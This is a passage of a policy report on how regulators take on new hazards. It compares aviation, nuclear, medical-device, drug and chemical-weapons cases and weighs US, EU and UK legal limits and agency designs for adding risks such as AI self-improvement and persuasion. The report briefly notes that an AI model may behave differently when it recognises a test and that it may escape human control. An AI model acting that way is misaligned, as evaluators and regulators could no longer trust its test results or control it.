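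Still, safety cases would make it easier for a regime to take on new risks. A legislature could require developers to show that a model is acceptably safe against loss of control, without choosing the tests itself. When an incident revealed a new way for agents to fail, the regulator could ask every developer to explain why its safety case still held, which would be much quicker than developing a new test. As with the EU's Model Reports, though, the regulator would need reviewers who know enough to notice a danger the developer had left out.

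## How have regulators of aircraft, reactors, medical devices, drugs and chemical weapons taken on new hazards?

Regulators in these five fields have usually taken on a new hazard by using a general power they already had. More permanent or detailed rules often came years later. In the fastest case, US drug officials banned a whole class of synthetic opioids 39 days after announcing they intended to. But an early rule can still miss the danger. The US aviation regulator wrote rules for the Boeing 787's batteries almost four years before it approved the aircraft, and the batteries still caught fire. As of April 2026, the nuclear regulator was still revising the rule covered here.

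### The Boeing 787's batteries

Under regulation 14 CFR 21.16, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes "special conditions" when an aircraft has a novel feature that existing safety standards do not adequately cover. The conditions apply to that model and to later versions with the same feature, and they must provide the same level of safety as the existing standards. The FAA can therefore address a new hazard without a new statute or changes to its general rules.

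In September 2004, Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries in the 787. These batteries are more prone than older kinds to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably and may catch fire. The FAA published proposed conditions for their use on 30 April 2007, and the nine final conditions took effect on 13 November, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007). Only a pilots' union commented, asking for stronger protection against fire and toxic gas. The FAA left the conditions unchanged, replying that they already dealt with these concerns.

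One condition described the coming problem almost exactly, requiring a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another battery failed on a flight in Japan and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the American 787s that day. They could not return to service until Boeing had redesigned the batteries and put them in steel enclosures that vent outside the aircraft. The order allowing the aircraft to fly again took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding.

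The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, explained how the FAA and Boeing had missed the problem. According to its report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had estimated that a cell would release gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the fleet's first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Boeing's estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells that had never failed, and the investigators found no documented comparison of industrial conditions with those on an aircraft.

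Boeing had also relied on a single test from 2006, in which the battery's manufacturer drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. That cell smoked, but the neighbouring cells did not. The manufacturer had tested an early version of the battery, without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft, and at a temperature far below the battery's maximum. When the NTSB repeated the test at the maximum temperature, the failure spread to every cell.

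Boeing and FAA officials testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause the runaway that the condition prohibited. In January 2007, three months before it proposed the conditions, the FAA approved a test plan that had no short-circuit test. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) pointed out that researchers in US Energy Department programmes had known since about 2000 that a short circuit in one cell could spread to others. Because the FAA had depended mainly on Boeing's expertise, the NTSB recommended appointing a panel of independent experts on new technology as early as possible.

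A joint FAA and Boeing team concluded in 2014 that the 787 was soundly designed and that both organisations had effective ways to find and correct problems. The quick grounding and redesign support the claim about correcting problems. The NTSB's account is more convincing on how well they found problems, because it traces the missing test to a specific mistaken assumption that several rounds of review missed.

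The FAA has continued to use special conditions, including for non-rechargeable lithium batteries in a later version of the same aircraft (FAA, *Special Conditions*, 2017).

### Aircraft attacks on nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider what would happen if someone deliberately flew an airliner into a reactor. It treated existing plants and future ones differently.

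On 25 February 2002, less than six months after the September 11 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every operating nuclear plant to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause. Plants had to have procedures for keeping the reactor and its spent fuel cool even after losing a large part of the site. The NRC considered these measures necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum it must ensure. It made them a permanent regulation in March 2009.

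The rule for new designs took much longer. NRC staff proposed a version in September 2006, but the commissioners rejected it the following April and asked for a different approach. The NRC published a new proposal in October 2007 and received 32 comment letters. The final rule, *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009), took effect on 13 July 2009, nearly eight years after the attacks.

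Under that rule, an applicant must analyse the impact of a large commercial aircraft on its design. It must show that either the reactor core would stay cool or the containment around it would stay intact, and that either the spent fuel would still be cooled or its storage pool would hold. The NRC did not require plants to defend against the aircraft, because it thought a private security force could not reasonably do so and regarded such an attack as an act by an enemy of the United States.

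Existing reactors did not have to meet the design standard. The NRC's "backfit" rule normally allows it to impose a new requirement on a licensed plant only if the requirement substantially improves safety and the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC can skip that test when a change is necessary for adequate protection, as it did in 2002. But it classified the 2009 design rule as an enhancement, because it believed the emergency procedures already gave the public adequate protection.

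The reactors operating in 2001, which had caused the immediate worry, never had to meet the new standard. Exempting them was a reasonable way to control costs, since strengthening a finished reactor is much harder than changing a design. Designs that the NRC had already certified did not have to meet the standard immediately either, though one company applied in June 2009 to amend the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor design, and the NRC later approved the change.

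Calling the rule an enhancement has also made it easier to remove. An executive order in April 2025 required the NRC to set expiry dates for some of its regulations. The NRC included the aircraft rule in December, using a fast procedure that works only if nobody raises significant objections. People objected, and the NRC (2026) withdrew that part in January. It tried again on 8 April 2026. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, the aircraft rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC seeks public input and decides to extend it by up to five years.

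The NRC received six significant objections to ending its aircraft impact assessment rule. Some objectors said that other regulations do not fully cover aircraft impacts and that the NRC had undervalued the rule's safety benefits, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026). The NRC replied that adequate protection does not depend on the rule, that its other requirements cover aircraft hazards where necessary, and that the rule's costs outweigh its benefit. The rule took almost eight years to make and could be removed sixteen months after the NRC first moved to end it.

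### Computer security in medical devices

In 2008, academic researchers showed in a laboratory that they could reprogram an implantable heart defibrillator by radio. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, treated computer security as part of safety. It could do this without a law that specifically mentioned cybersecurity because it had a general duty to check that devices were reasonably safe and effective, and manufacturers already had to analyse the risks of their designs.

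The US Food and Drug Administration took on the cybersecurity of medical devices mainly through guidance. In 2005, it advised manufacturers on maintaining networked devices that use commercial software. In October 2014, it set out what companies should tell it about cybersecurity when they applied to sell a device, and in December 2016 it issued guidance on handling security weaknesses found after sale.

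FDA guidance does not bind companies, which can satisfy the law in other ways, but a company that needs the FDA's permission has a strong reason to follow it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which examines whether this kind of approval would suit frontier AI, argues that a regulator's ability to write new testing rules depends heavily on its control over what reaches the market. The same guidance would probably have had much less effect if it had come from an agency that could not refuse an application.

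The FDA had less control over devices already in use. In August 2017, it approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to fix weaknesses that someone nearby could have exploited to drain the battery or change the heart's pacing. Patients had to visit a clinic to receive the update, and the update itself carried a small risk.

Congress gave the FDA explicit power over cybersecurity in a spending law signed on 29 December 2022, more than eight years after the 2014 guidance. The new section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that applies to sell one must have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale, processes for keeping the device secure, and a list of its software components. The FDA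 gave companies until 1 October 2023 before it would generally refuse to accept applications on these grounds alone.

The statute made clear that the FDA could demand this information. It also avoided a list of attack methods, which would soon have become outdated. A company has to keep looking for weaknesses and release updates, so its duties extend to kinds of attack that nobody knew about when Congress passed the law. But the duties begin with a new application, so a device that the FDA authorised before March 2023 generally falls outside section 524B unless its maker changes it enough to need a new review. Hospitals may use these older devices for many years.

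### Fentanyl and its chemical relatives

American drug law relies heavily on lists. Making, selling or possessing a substance in Schedule I, the strictest category, is illegal outside approved research. To add a substance permanently, officials normally must get a scientific evaluation from the health department, consider eight factors and offer a hearing. A chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule to make an unlisted drug long before officials finish this process.

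Congress has tried two ways around this problem. In 1984, it let the Attorney General list a substance temporarily "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", after giving 30 days' notice and considering only three of the eight factors. Since 2012, temporary listings can last up to two years, with a possible third while officials work on a permanent one. In 1986, Congress added an open definition, under which a substance "substantially similar" to a listed drug can count as a Schedule I drug if it is intended for human consumption. Prosecutors have to prove the similarity in court in each case, which is slow and uncertain.

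In 2015, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which uses the temporary power on the Attorney General's behalf, began listing new relatives of the opioid fentanyl one or two at a time, but illegal laboratories kept producing others. On 29 December 2017, the DEA announced that it would list the whole class, and its order took effect on 6 February 2018. The order defined the class by five kinds of change to fentanyl's chemical structure, so it covered many substances that nobody had made yet.

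A permanent decision took more than seven years. On 6 February 2020, the day the emergency order was due to expire, Congress extended the listing for fifteen months. It then passed further extensions, each close to a deadline, without settling whether the listing was a good long-term rule. The HALT Fentanyl Act, signed on 16 July 2025, made the class-wide listing permanent.

Scientists and civil liberties groups hesitated because a molecule's structure does not prove that it acts like fentanyl. The class could therefore include harmless substances or even useful medicines, and Schedule I makes research on them harder. The 2025 Act partly answers this objection by simplifying the rules for researchers. The fentanyl order also did not cover nitazenes, another family of powerful synthetic opioids, because they have a different structure. The DEA temporarily listed one of them, isotonitazene,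 in August 2020 and has had to add others since.

### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, combines an open definition with lists. It bans any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and the type and quantity fit that use. The treaty's three schedules list chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection. An unlisted nerve agent is therefore already illegal as a weapon, and adding it to a schedule determines how closely inspectors watch for it.

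The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s, and a Russian chemist revealed the programme in 1992. The agents were still not on the treaty's schedules when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018. The treaty's open definition allowed its organisation, the OPCW, to help investigate straight away, and in April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

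Changing the schedules took longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own. The treaty's members adopted versions of both by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, twenty-seven months after the attack. These were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty began.

The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW reported in October that the poison was structurally similar to the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the schedules. The general ban still applied to it.

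Governments had some reason not to list these agents earlier, because others could learn from a detailed entry which chemicals work. But unlisted agents are not subject to the routine declarations and inspections that Schedule 1 requires, which might reveal a programme before anyone uses its weapons. The open definition also cannot force a state to give up a weapon it keeps secretly.

### Lessons from the five cases

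| Field | Power already available | First response | Later rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft batteries | Special conditions for novel designs | Three years after Boeing raised its plans | Redesigned batteries, April 2013 | No test for the failure that happened |
| Nuclear plants | Orders to licensed plants | Under six months after the attacks | Design rule after nearly eight years | Existing reactors exempt from the design rule |
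| Medical devices | Review of safety before sale | Guidance from 2005, expanded in 2014 | Statute in December 2022 | Devices already in use largely outside the statute |
| Fentanyl class | Temporary listing | 39 days after the announcement | Statute after more than seven years | Similar drugs outside the class |
| Novichok agents | Ban on all chemical weapons | Covered from the start | New schedule entries after 27 months | A related poison outside the new entries |

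A broad power gives a regulator time to write a better rule, but regulators and legislators may use that time badly. The FAA had several years before the 787 flew passengers and still did not ask for the right test. Congress had two years to decide about the chemical relatives of fentanyl and used all of that time. A temporary measure probably needs a deadline for a real decision as well as an expiry date, because it can easily be renewed again and again without anyone examining it properly.

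Regulators need a separate power over products already in use. New design standards did not apply to older reactors, and the device statute left out much older equipment. The FAA's ability to ground every American 787 within a day of the second battery failure mattered more than the quality of the conditions it had originally set. The NRC's 2002 order, a less drastic example, could not make old reactors stronger, but it changed how operators ran them.

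Lists and open definitions work better together than separately. The open definition of a chemical weapon made Novichok illegal from the start, while the schedules list exactly what governments must declare. America's definition of a "substantially similar" drug was less useful because prosecutors had to argue about chemistry in each case. An open definition is most helpful when someone can apply it quickly and others can still challenge the result.

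The record of acting before anyone gets hurt is not very encouraging. The nuclear, fentanyl and Novichok changes all followed deaths or attacks. The FAA acted earlier because Boeing had to ask for approval, and the FDA's guidance developed partly because researchers published weaknesses. Someone eventually acted in all five cases, so they cannot show how often regulators miss a new hazard altogether.

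### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aircraft change slowly enough for a three-year rulemaking to be tolerable. Boeing applied for approval of the 787 in March 2003 and received it in August 2011, so the battery conditions did not obviously delay anything. By contrast, newer AI models came out before the 2025 biology trial had finished. But an aircraft maker has to settle its design early and finds later changes expensive, whereas an AI developer can often add a safeguard much more quickly. For AI, slow rulemaking is therefore a bigger problem than slow repairs, except with open-weight models.

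The failure mechanisms are also better understood in the older fields. Battery researchers, whom the FAA could have consulted, already knew how a fire in one cell could spread to the next. Nobody understands as well when an AI agent will start ignoring its instructions. Carpenter and Ezell explain that regulators in biomedicine know where to look for most dangers. For example, they can measure liver damage, and doctors know what it leads to. With AI, regulators may not be able to list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely each one is.

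Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and devices, and frontier AI meets only some of them:

- **A clear product.** A drug is a particular molecule. A developer or customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval, and its risks may change.
- **Known companies.** A small number of firms build the most expensive models, which helps a regulator. Cheaper training or widely available model weights could bring in many more.
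- **Good measurements.** Drug trials can observe known side effects in large samples. AI tests usually look for problems that the testers have already imagined, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
- **Visible testing.** Companies register drugs before human trials, and hospitals, outside scientists and statisticians take part. AI developers do much of their testing privately.
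- **Visible development.** Selling an unapproved drug widely is difficult to hide. Large training runs also leave traces, because they need big data centres, but smaller changes to a model may not.

Another difference is that a drug kept off the market is unlikely to hurt anyone, while an unreleased AI model can still do damage, as in the Hugging Face attack, or be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for some kinds of development as well as for release.

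Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish promised studies once a drug is on the market. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for new drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition that its developer finished the tests later would need a way to enforce that condition. It helps the FDA that drug companies keep returning with new products and want to stay on good terms with it. Frontier AI developers release models even more often, so the same incentive might work well for AI, but only if the regulator could refuse to approve their next model.

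The history of drug regulation makes an imperfect start look less worrying. A 1906 law let the US government remove bad drugs from sale but not block most new ones beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Statistics and clinical trials improved alongside these rules, and crises pushed Congress to act. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators might similarly use registration, incident reports and other light rules to learn what a workable approval system needs. But they warn that some AI disasters could be hard to recover from, which would leave regulators little chance to correct their mistakes and learn from them.

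## What legal limits apply to a regulator that adds risks?

A regulator is legally safest when the legislature has explicitly given it the power to add risks and set criteria for doing so. An American agency that relied on a vague mandate would probably face a lawsuit over every important addition, and could easily lose. In the EU, only the legislature can make the essential choices. This account covers court decisions up to February 2026 and legal commentary up to July 2026.

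### One rule under three statutes

Suppose Congress creates an agency to prevent "catastrophic risk" from frontier models. A year later, the agency becomes worried about recursive self-improvement, which the statute does not mention. It issues a rule that developers must test for this ability and may not release a model until the agency accepts the results. A developer sues. Its chances depend heavily on which of these clauses Congress wrote:

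1. A bare mandate: the agency "shall prevent catastrophic risk from frontier models".
2. A mandate with criteria: the agency may also add a kind of risk by rule, if published evidence shows that frontier models could foreseeably kill more than 50 people in that way and that existing requirements do not deal with it.
3. A closed list: catastrophic risk "means" a risk from CBRN weapons, cyberattack or a model's escape from human control.

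### Can Congress hand over the choice?

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine stops Congress from giving that power away. Congress can still give agencies broad discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle". Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. This test is easy to pass, and the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

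The 2025 case was about a fund, financed by telephone companies, that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers objected that Congress had described the subsidised service as "evolving" and had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) add principles of its own. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The FCC could change which services it subsidised over time, but they had to be essential, affordable and widely used, and the subsidies could go only to the groups Congress had named. Any principle the FCC added had to be consistent with the rest of the Act, so it could not use one to avoid those conditions.

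The second clause works in much the same way. The agency can add risks to the list, but it cannot change the tests a risk must meet to be added. The bare mandate states a policy but sets hardly any boundaries. Courts would probably uphold it too, because they have accepted phrases as loose as "the public interest". But they expect more guidance from Congress when an agency has more power, and the power to keep a leading AI model off the market is substantial.

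A related doctrine limits what private bodies can do. The Court allowed the FCC's fund to rely on a private company for financial projections because the FCC can revise them and makes the final decision. An independent verification organisation could therefore test for self-improvement and recommend adding it to the list, but the agency would have to remain free to reject the recommendation.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests that the Supreme Court is losing interest in the nondelegation doctrine because two other changes now achieve much of what the doctrine would. Both threaten the hypothetical rule more than the doctrine does.

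### Did Congress clearly give the agency this power?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that such a general phrase did not authorise the agency to restructure the energy market.

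Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have "no doubt" that approval regulation for AI would raise an issue under the doctrine, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. The developer in the hypothetical case would argue that Congress does not hide control over an industry's future in the words "catastrophic risk". The agency would reply that controlling frontier AI was the whole purpose of the statute, a much better answer than the EPA had. The agency might still lose if the judges thought Congress had only weapons and attacks in mind.

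An emergency might not exempt a regulator from the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six relied on the doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The doctrine may still have six votes in a purely domestic case, because the three dissenters had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*.

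The agency also cannot count on judges to accept its interpretation. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Mark and Scher explain that an agency's interpretation may still persuade judges if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. An agency adding a new risk has trouble showing consistency because it has never interpreted the statute that way before.

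Under the bare mandate, a judge would decide whether self-improvement is a "catastrophic risk", since any harm it causes is indirect. Under the second clause, Congress has explicitly given the agency that decision, so the dispute would be over whether the evidence meets the criteria. *Loper Bright* allows such discretion, although judges still enforce its limits. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* when she read the FCC's powers narrowly.

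The closed list leaves the agency very little room to add risks. In the tariff case, six justices noted that the emergency law listed nine things a president may do and that taxing imports was not among them. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a list of risks. The agency's best argument for covering self-improvement would be that it is a warning sign of escape from human control, which is on the list. That argument might justify a test, but it would be harder to use it to justify blocking a model that had not tried to escape.

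| Clause | Is the statute itself safe? | Could the agency add self-improvement? | Developer's best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mandate | Probably | Doubtful | Congress never clearly gave the agency so much power |
| Mandate with criteria | Very probably | Probably, with good evidence | The evidence does not meet the criteria |
| Closed list | Almost certainly | Only as part of a listed risk | Congress left it out |

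The bare mandate is the most open to legal challenge. An agency that added an unrelated risk to a closed list would be more certain to lose, but its own lawyers would probably stop it from trying. Under a bare mandate, the agency could reasonably believe it had the power to add a risk, spend a year writing the rule and then lose in court. The same argument would return with the next new risk. Developers could also challenge the statute itself under the nondelegation doctrine.

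However, the second clause may be hard to satisfy when a danger is new, because evidence that it could foreseeably kill 50 people may not exist yet. If Congress makes the criteria stricter, the agency's additions will be easier to defend but will come later. Congress would also have to authorise the remedies. Mark and Scher think the statute should clearly cover the most drastic steps, such as restricting the release of open-weight models.

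### How long would the rule take, and could Congress cancel it?

Even an agency with clear authority normally has to use notice-and-comment rulemaking. For an important rule, a White House office can take up to 90 days to review the proposal. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take 240 days, or 360 if the agency allows 180 days for comments on a complex rule. These totals exclude the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments.

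The rule must also be well reasoned. A court can strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. Mark and Scher warn that an agency needs to do a lot of research before it starts, and the models may have changed by then.

An agency can skip public comments if it has "good cause", meaning that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts interpret this exception narrowly, but they have applied it to security threats. In 2003, aviation officials adopted a rule for revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk, without asking for comments. A federal appeals court accepted this, although the September 11 attacks had happened more than a year earlier. The AI agency would have a good argument for an immediate rule if a model had just started improving itself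 in an unexpected way, but a poor one if researchers had been discussing the problem for years while the agency waited.

Congress can avoid some of these delays by exempting the agency from White House review or from the comment requirement when it writes the statute.

Congress can also cancel a finished rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a simple majority in each chamber can pass a resolution of disapproval, and for a limited time senators cannot filibuster it. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto, so a rule is most at risk just after a new president takes office. Once Congress has disapproved a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a later law authorises it. An agency that adds self-improvement to the risks it covers shortly before an election could therefore lose the power to add it again.

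### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The developer could also rely on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided how the Amendment applies to software or to text from language models. In the 1990s, lower courts struck down export rules on publishing encryption software, partly because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. For similar reasons, Mark and Scher think the Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train models. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which are machine instructions that humans can't read. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech, though the lawsuit was still at an early stage.

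If the First Amendment does apply, a rule that requires permission before release is a "prior restraint". Mark and Scher think such a rule could still be lawful if the agency has clear standards, decides promptly and must justify any refusal, and if the developer can go to court. The bare mandate is weak on this point too, because it contains no standards.

The legal standard also depends on which risk the regulator adds. A test of whether a model can rewrite its own training code is about what the model does, so a court might require only that the rule be substantially related to an important public interest. A ban on instructions for biological weapons restricts particular content, so the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld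 a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution. They are less sure about loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative. Rules on mass persuasion would be even harder to defend, because the First Amendment protects most attempts to persuade people, including propaganda.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that officials could use approval powers to punish companies they dislike. It considers this risk especially high for products that can create expressive content. Published criteria and quick access to a judge would reduce the risk. The government imposed the June 2026 export controls without published criteria or prior independent review.

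### What can the government do under existing laws?

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the government could license frontier AI without a new statute. Their short answer was "no", but they found several existing laws that could serve part of the same purpose.

| Existing law | What it could support | Main limit |
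|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training, security and test results | Holding back a model would be a new and doubtful use |
| Export controls | Licences for foreign access to unpublished models | Generally do not cover software that is already public |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Safety conditions on dealings with foreigners | Needs a foreign emergency; exempts "informational materials" |
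| Rules on federal contracts | Safety conditions for suppliers | A company can give up its contracts |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices; studies of the industry | Made for consumer protection, not weapons |

The first of these would be the most useful for a new risk, because the government could ask developers whether they had tested for it. The reporting duty in Biden's order relied on this law. Critics said the law was meant to increase production, not restrict it, but Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious. Mark and Scher take the objection more seriously and consider the law too risky a basis for restricting releases. The two papers disagree less than it seems, since collecting information is a much smaller step than blocking a product. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order. The version of the law that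 Bullock and colleagues studied was due to expire in September 2025, so any new use would also depend on its renewal.

Export controls have a large gap because they exempt published software. Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, the current regulations generally no longer apply. Officials could try to act before publication, but the developer would then have its strongest First Amendment argument.

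After the tariff decision, a president can still use the emergency powers law in the table to block transactions with foreigners, which the law expressly allows. But if a president tried to use that power to create a general licensing system for American developers, the justices would probably be suspicious in the same way.

More recent commentators agree that the government's powers are limited. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, concluded in May that the administration had no authority to require vetting of frontier models, and proposed a voluntary scheme instead. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, written after Trump called off the first version of his June order, argue that stable policy will have to come from Congress. None of these existing laws lets an agency add a risk to a general list that binds every American developer.

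### Essential elements and the Meroni doctrine in the EU

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the European Commission to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law through delegated acts. Parliament and the Council must make the essential choices, because they answer to voters and national governments. That law must also define the aims, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power.

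The EU's Court of Justice decides which matters are essential and so must be left to the legislature. In 2012, it annulled rules on patrolling sea borders that the Council had adopted without the full legislative process. The rules let border guards stop and search ships and take people to other countries. The Court held that the legislature had to decide on such powers because they involve political choices and seriously affect fundamental rights.

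The AI Act lets the Commission add new uses of AI to its list of high-risk systems within this limit. Each new use must fall in an area the legislature has already listed and be at least as risky as the uses already on the list. This is close to the second American clause. For frontier models, the Commission could argue that the open definition of systemic risk already covers self-improvement. It probably could not use a delegated act to remove the requirement that a risk come from high-impact capabilities, because that would impose serious duties on companies the legislature had left out.

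The Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 case, limits the powers that EU institutions can delegate to other bodies. The authority in charge of Europe's coal and steel market had let two private bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. The Court ruled that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, under strict supervision, but not wide discretion over policy, because that would let bodies with no responsibility under the treaty make the policy decisions.

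The Court has since become somewhat more flexible. In 2014, it upheld the EU financial markets agency's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency, because the law set detailed conditions and courts could review each ban. A separate EU agency for AI could probably add risks under similar conditions, but it could not have full discretion to decide what counts as systemic. This limit does not affect the AI Office, because it is part of the Commission, or the scientific panel, because its alerts are not binding.

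### Ministerial powers in the United Kingdom

British ministers can sometimes amend an Act of Parliament by regulation, under provisions known as Henry VIII clauses. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets a minister add to its list of priority offences this way, and in 2024 the government added sharing intimate images without consent. A similar clause in an AI law could add a risk within months. Critics object that these clauses let ministers rewrite laws with little scrutiny. Parliament can usually only accept or reject the regulations, not amend them, and it very rarely rejects any. A House of Lords committee warned in 2021 that such practices were shifting power from Parliament to the government. Courts provide some protection, since the UK Supreme Court held in 2016 that judges should interpret these powers narrowly if their scope is in doubt.

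## Which institutional design would let a regime add risks quickly and accountably?

The most promising design probably divides the decision between the legislature, which would decide which kinds of harm matter, and an expert agency, which would add particular risks under published criteria. Each addition would be temporary at first, and courts would review the agency's work. Neither the EU's rules nor the main House bill combines all of these parts, though the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed something close. This account covers proposals published up to September 2026.

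Large-scale persuasion by AI is a useful example for comparing designs. The evidence is recent and fairly strong, only some regimes list the risk, and people disagree about whether governments should police it.

### The evidence on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

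The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length, so one possible safeguard is for a company to slow a model down or shorten its messages when a customer uses it for political canvassing.

For a regulator, this is good evidence of uplift in one-to-one text conversations but much weaker evidence about elections, where many people would close the chat window. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one from 2025 in which Hackenburg's team found that factual richness mattered more than model size or personalisation. Another team found in 2025 that AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts. Researchers still disagree about personalisation, because a 2024 study found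 that messages tailored to a person's psychology worked significantly better.

These results create two problems for regulating persuasion. If size is not the main factor, a threshold based on compute or spending may miss some highly persuasive models. And if a model persuades people with relevant facts, as a good campaigner does, the law has to define what makes that persuasion harmful.

### The legislature

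The case for leaving the list to the legislature is that its members answer to voters and companies can plan for a statute. This argument is especially strong for persuasion, because a rule about political speech from unelected officials would look suspicious even if they meant well. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, agrees that elected governments rather than laboratories should decide how fast AI develops.

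The main objection is delay, which may continue even after a vote. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of the OpenAI blueprint with the same title, gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Legislators also have a personal interest in this risk, since they run campaigns and may want to use the same tools.

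### An agency that can refuse a licence

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes an independent American regulator in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Data centres above a certain capacity would need a separate licence, as would companies that build applications on a licensed model. A board of experts would decide which capabilities and thresholds matter for licensing, and could order a dangerous model shut down.

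The strongest argument for such an agency is that full-time experts with a duty to the public can act before anyone gets hurt. ControlAI would not ban persuasive capabilities outright, but the board could probably add them to the licensing requirements without a vote in Congress. The application licence would also help, because a company selling an automated canvasser would have to declare the product's purpose.

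The main objection is that officials may abuse this power. The Cato Institute expects an agency that approves models to produce "regulatory capture, politicization, and legal uncertainty". It compares such an agency with the FDA, which it says could impose extra reviews on a drug for political reasons. This warning is most convincing for persuasion, because an official who decides whether a model is too good at changing political opinions will have views about which opinions it should change.

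ControlAI's design partly deals with this. The agency would have several commissioners with staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. But the president would choose the chair, and one party could still hold a majority. ControlAI would also fund the agency through fees from the companies it regulates, as the FDA does. That could protect it from budget cuts, but the agency might hesitate to shut down a company that pays a large share of its costs.

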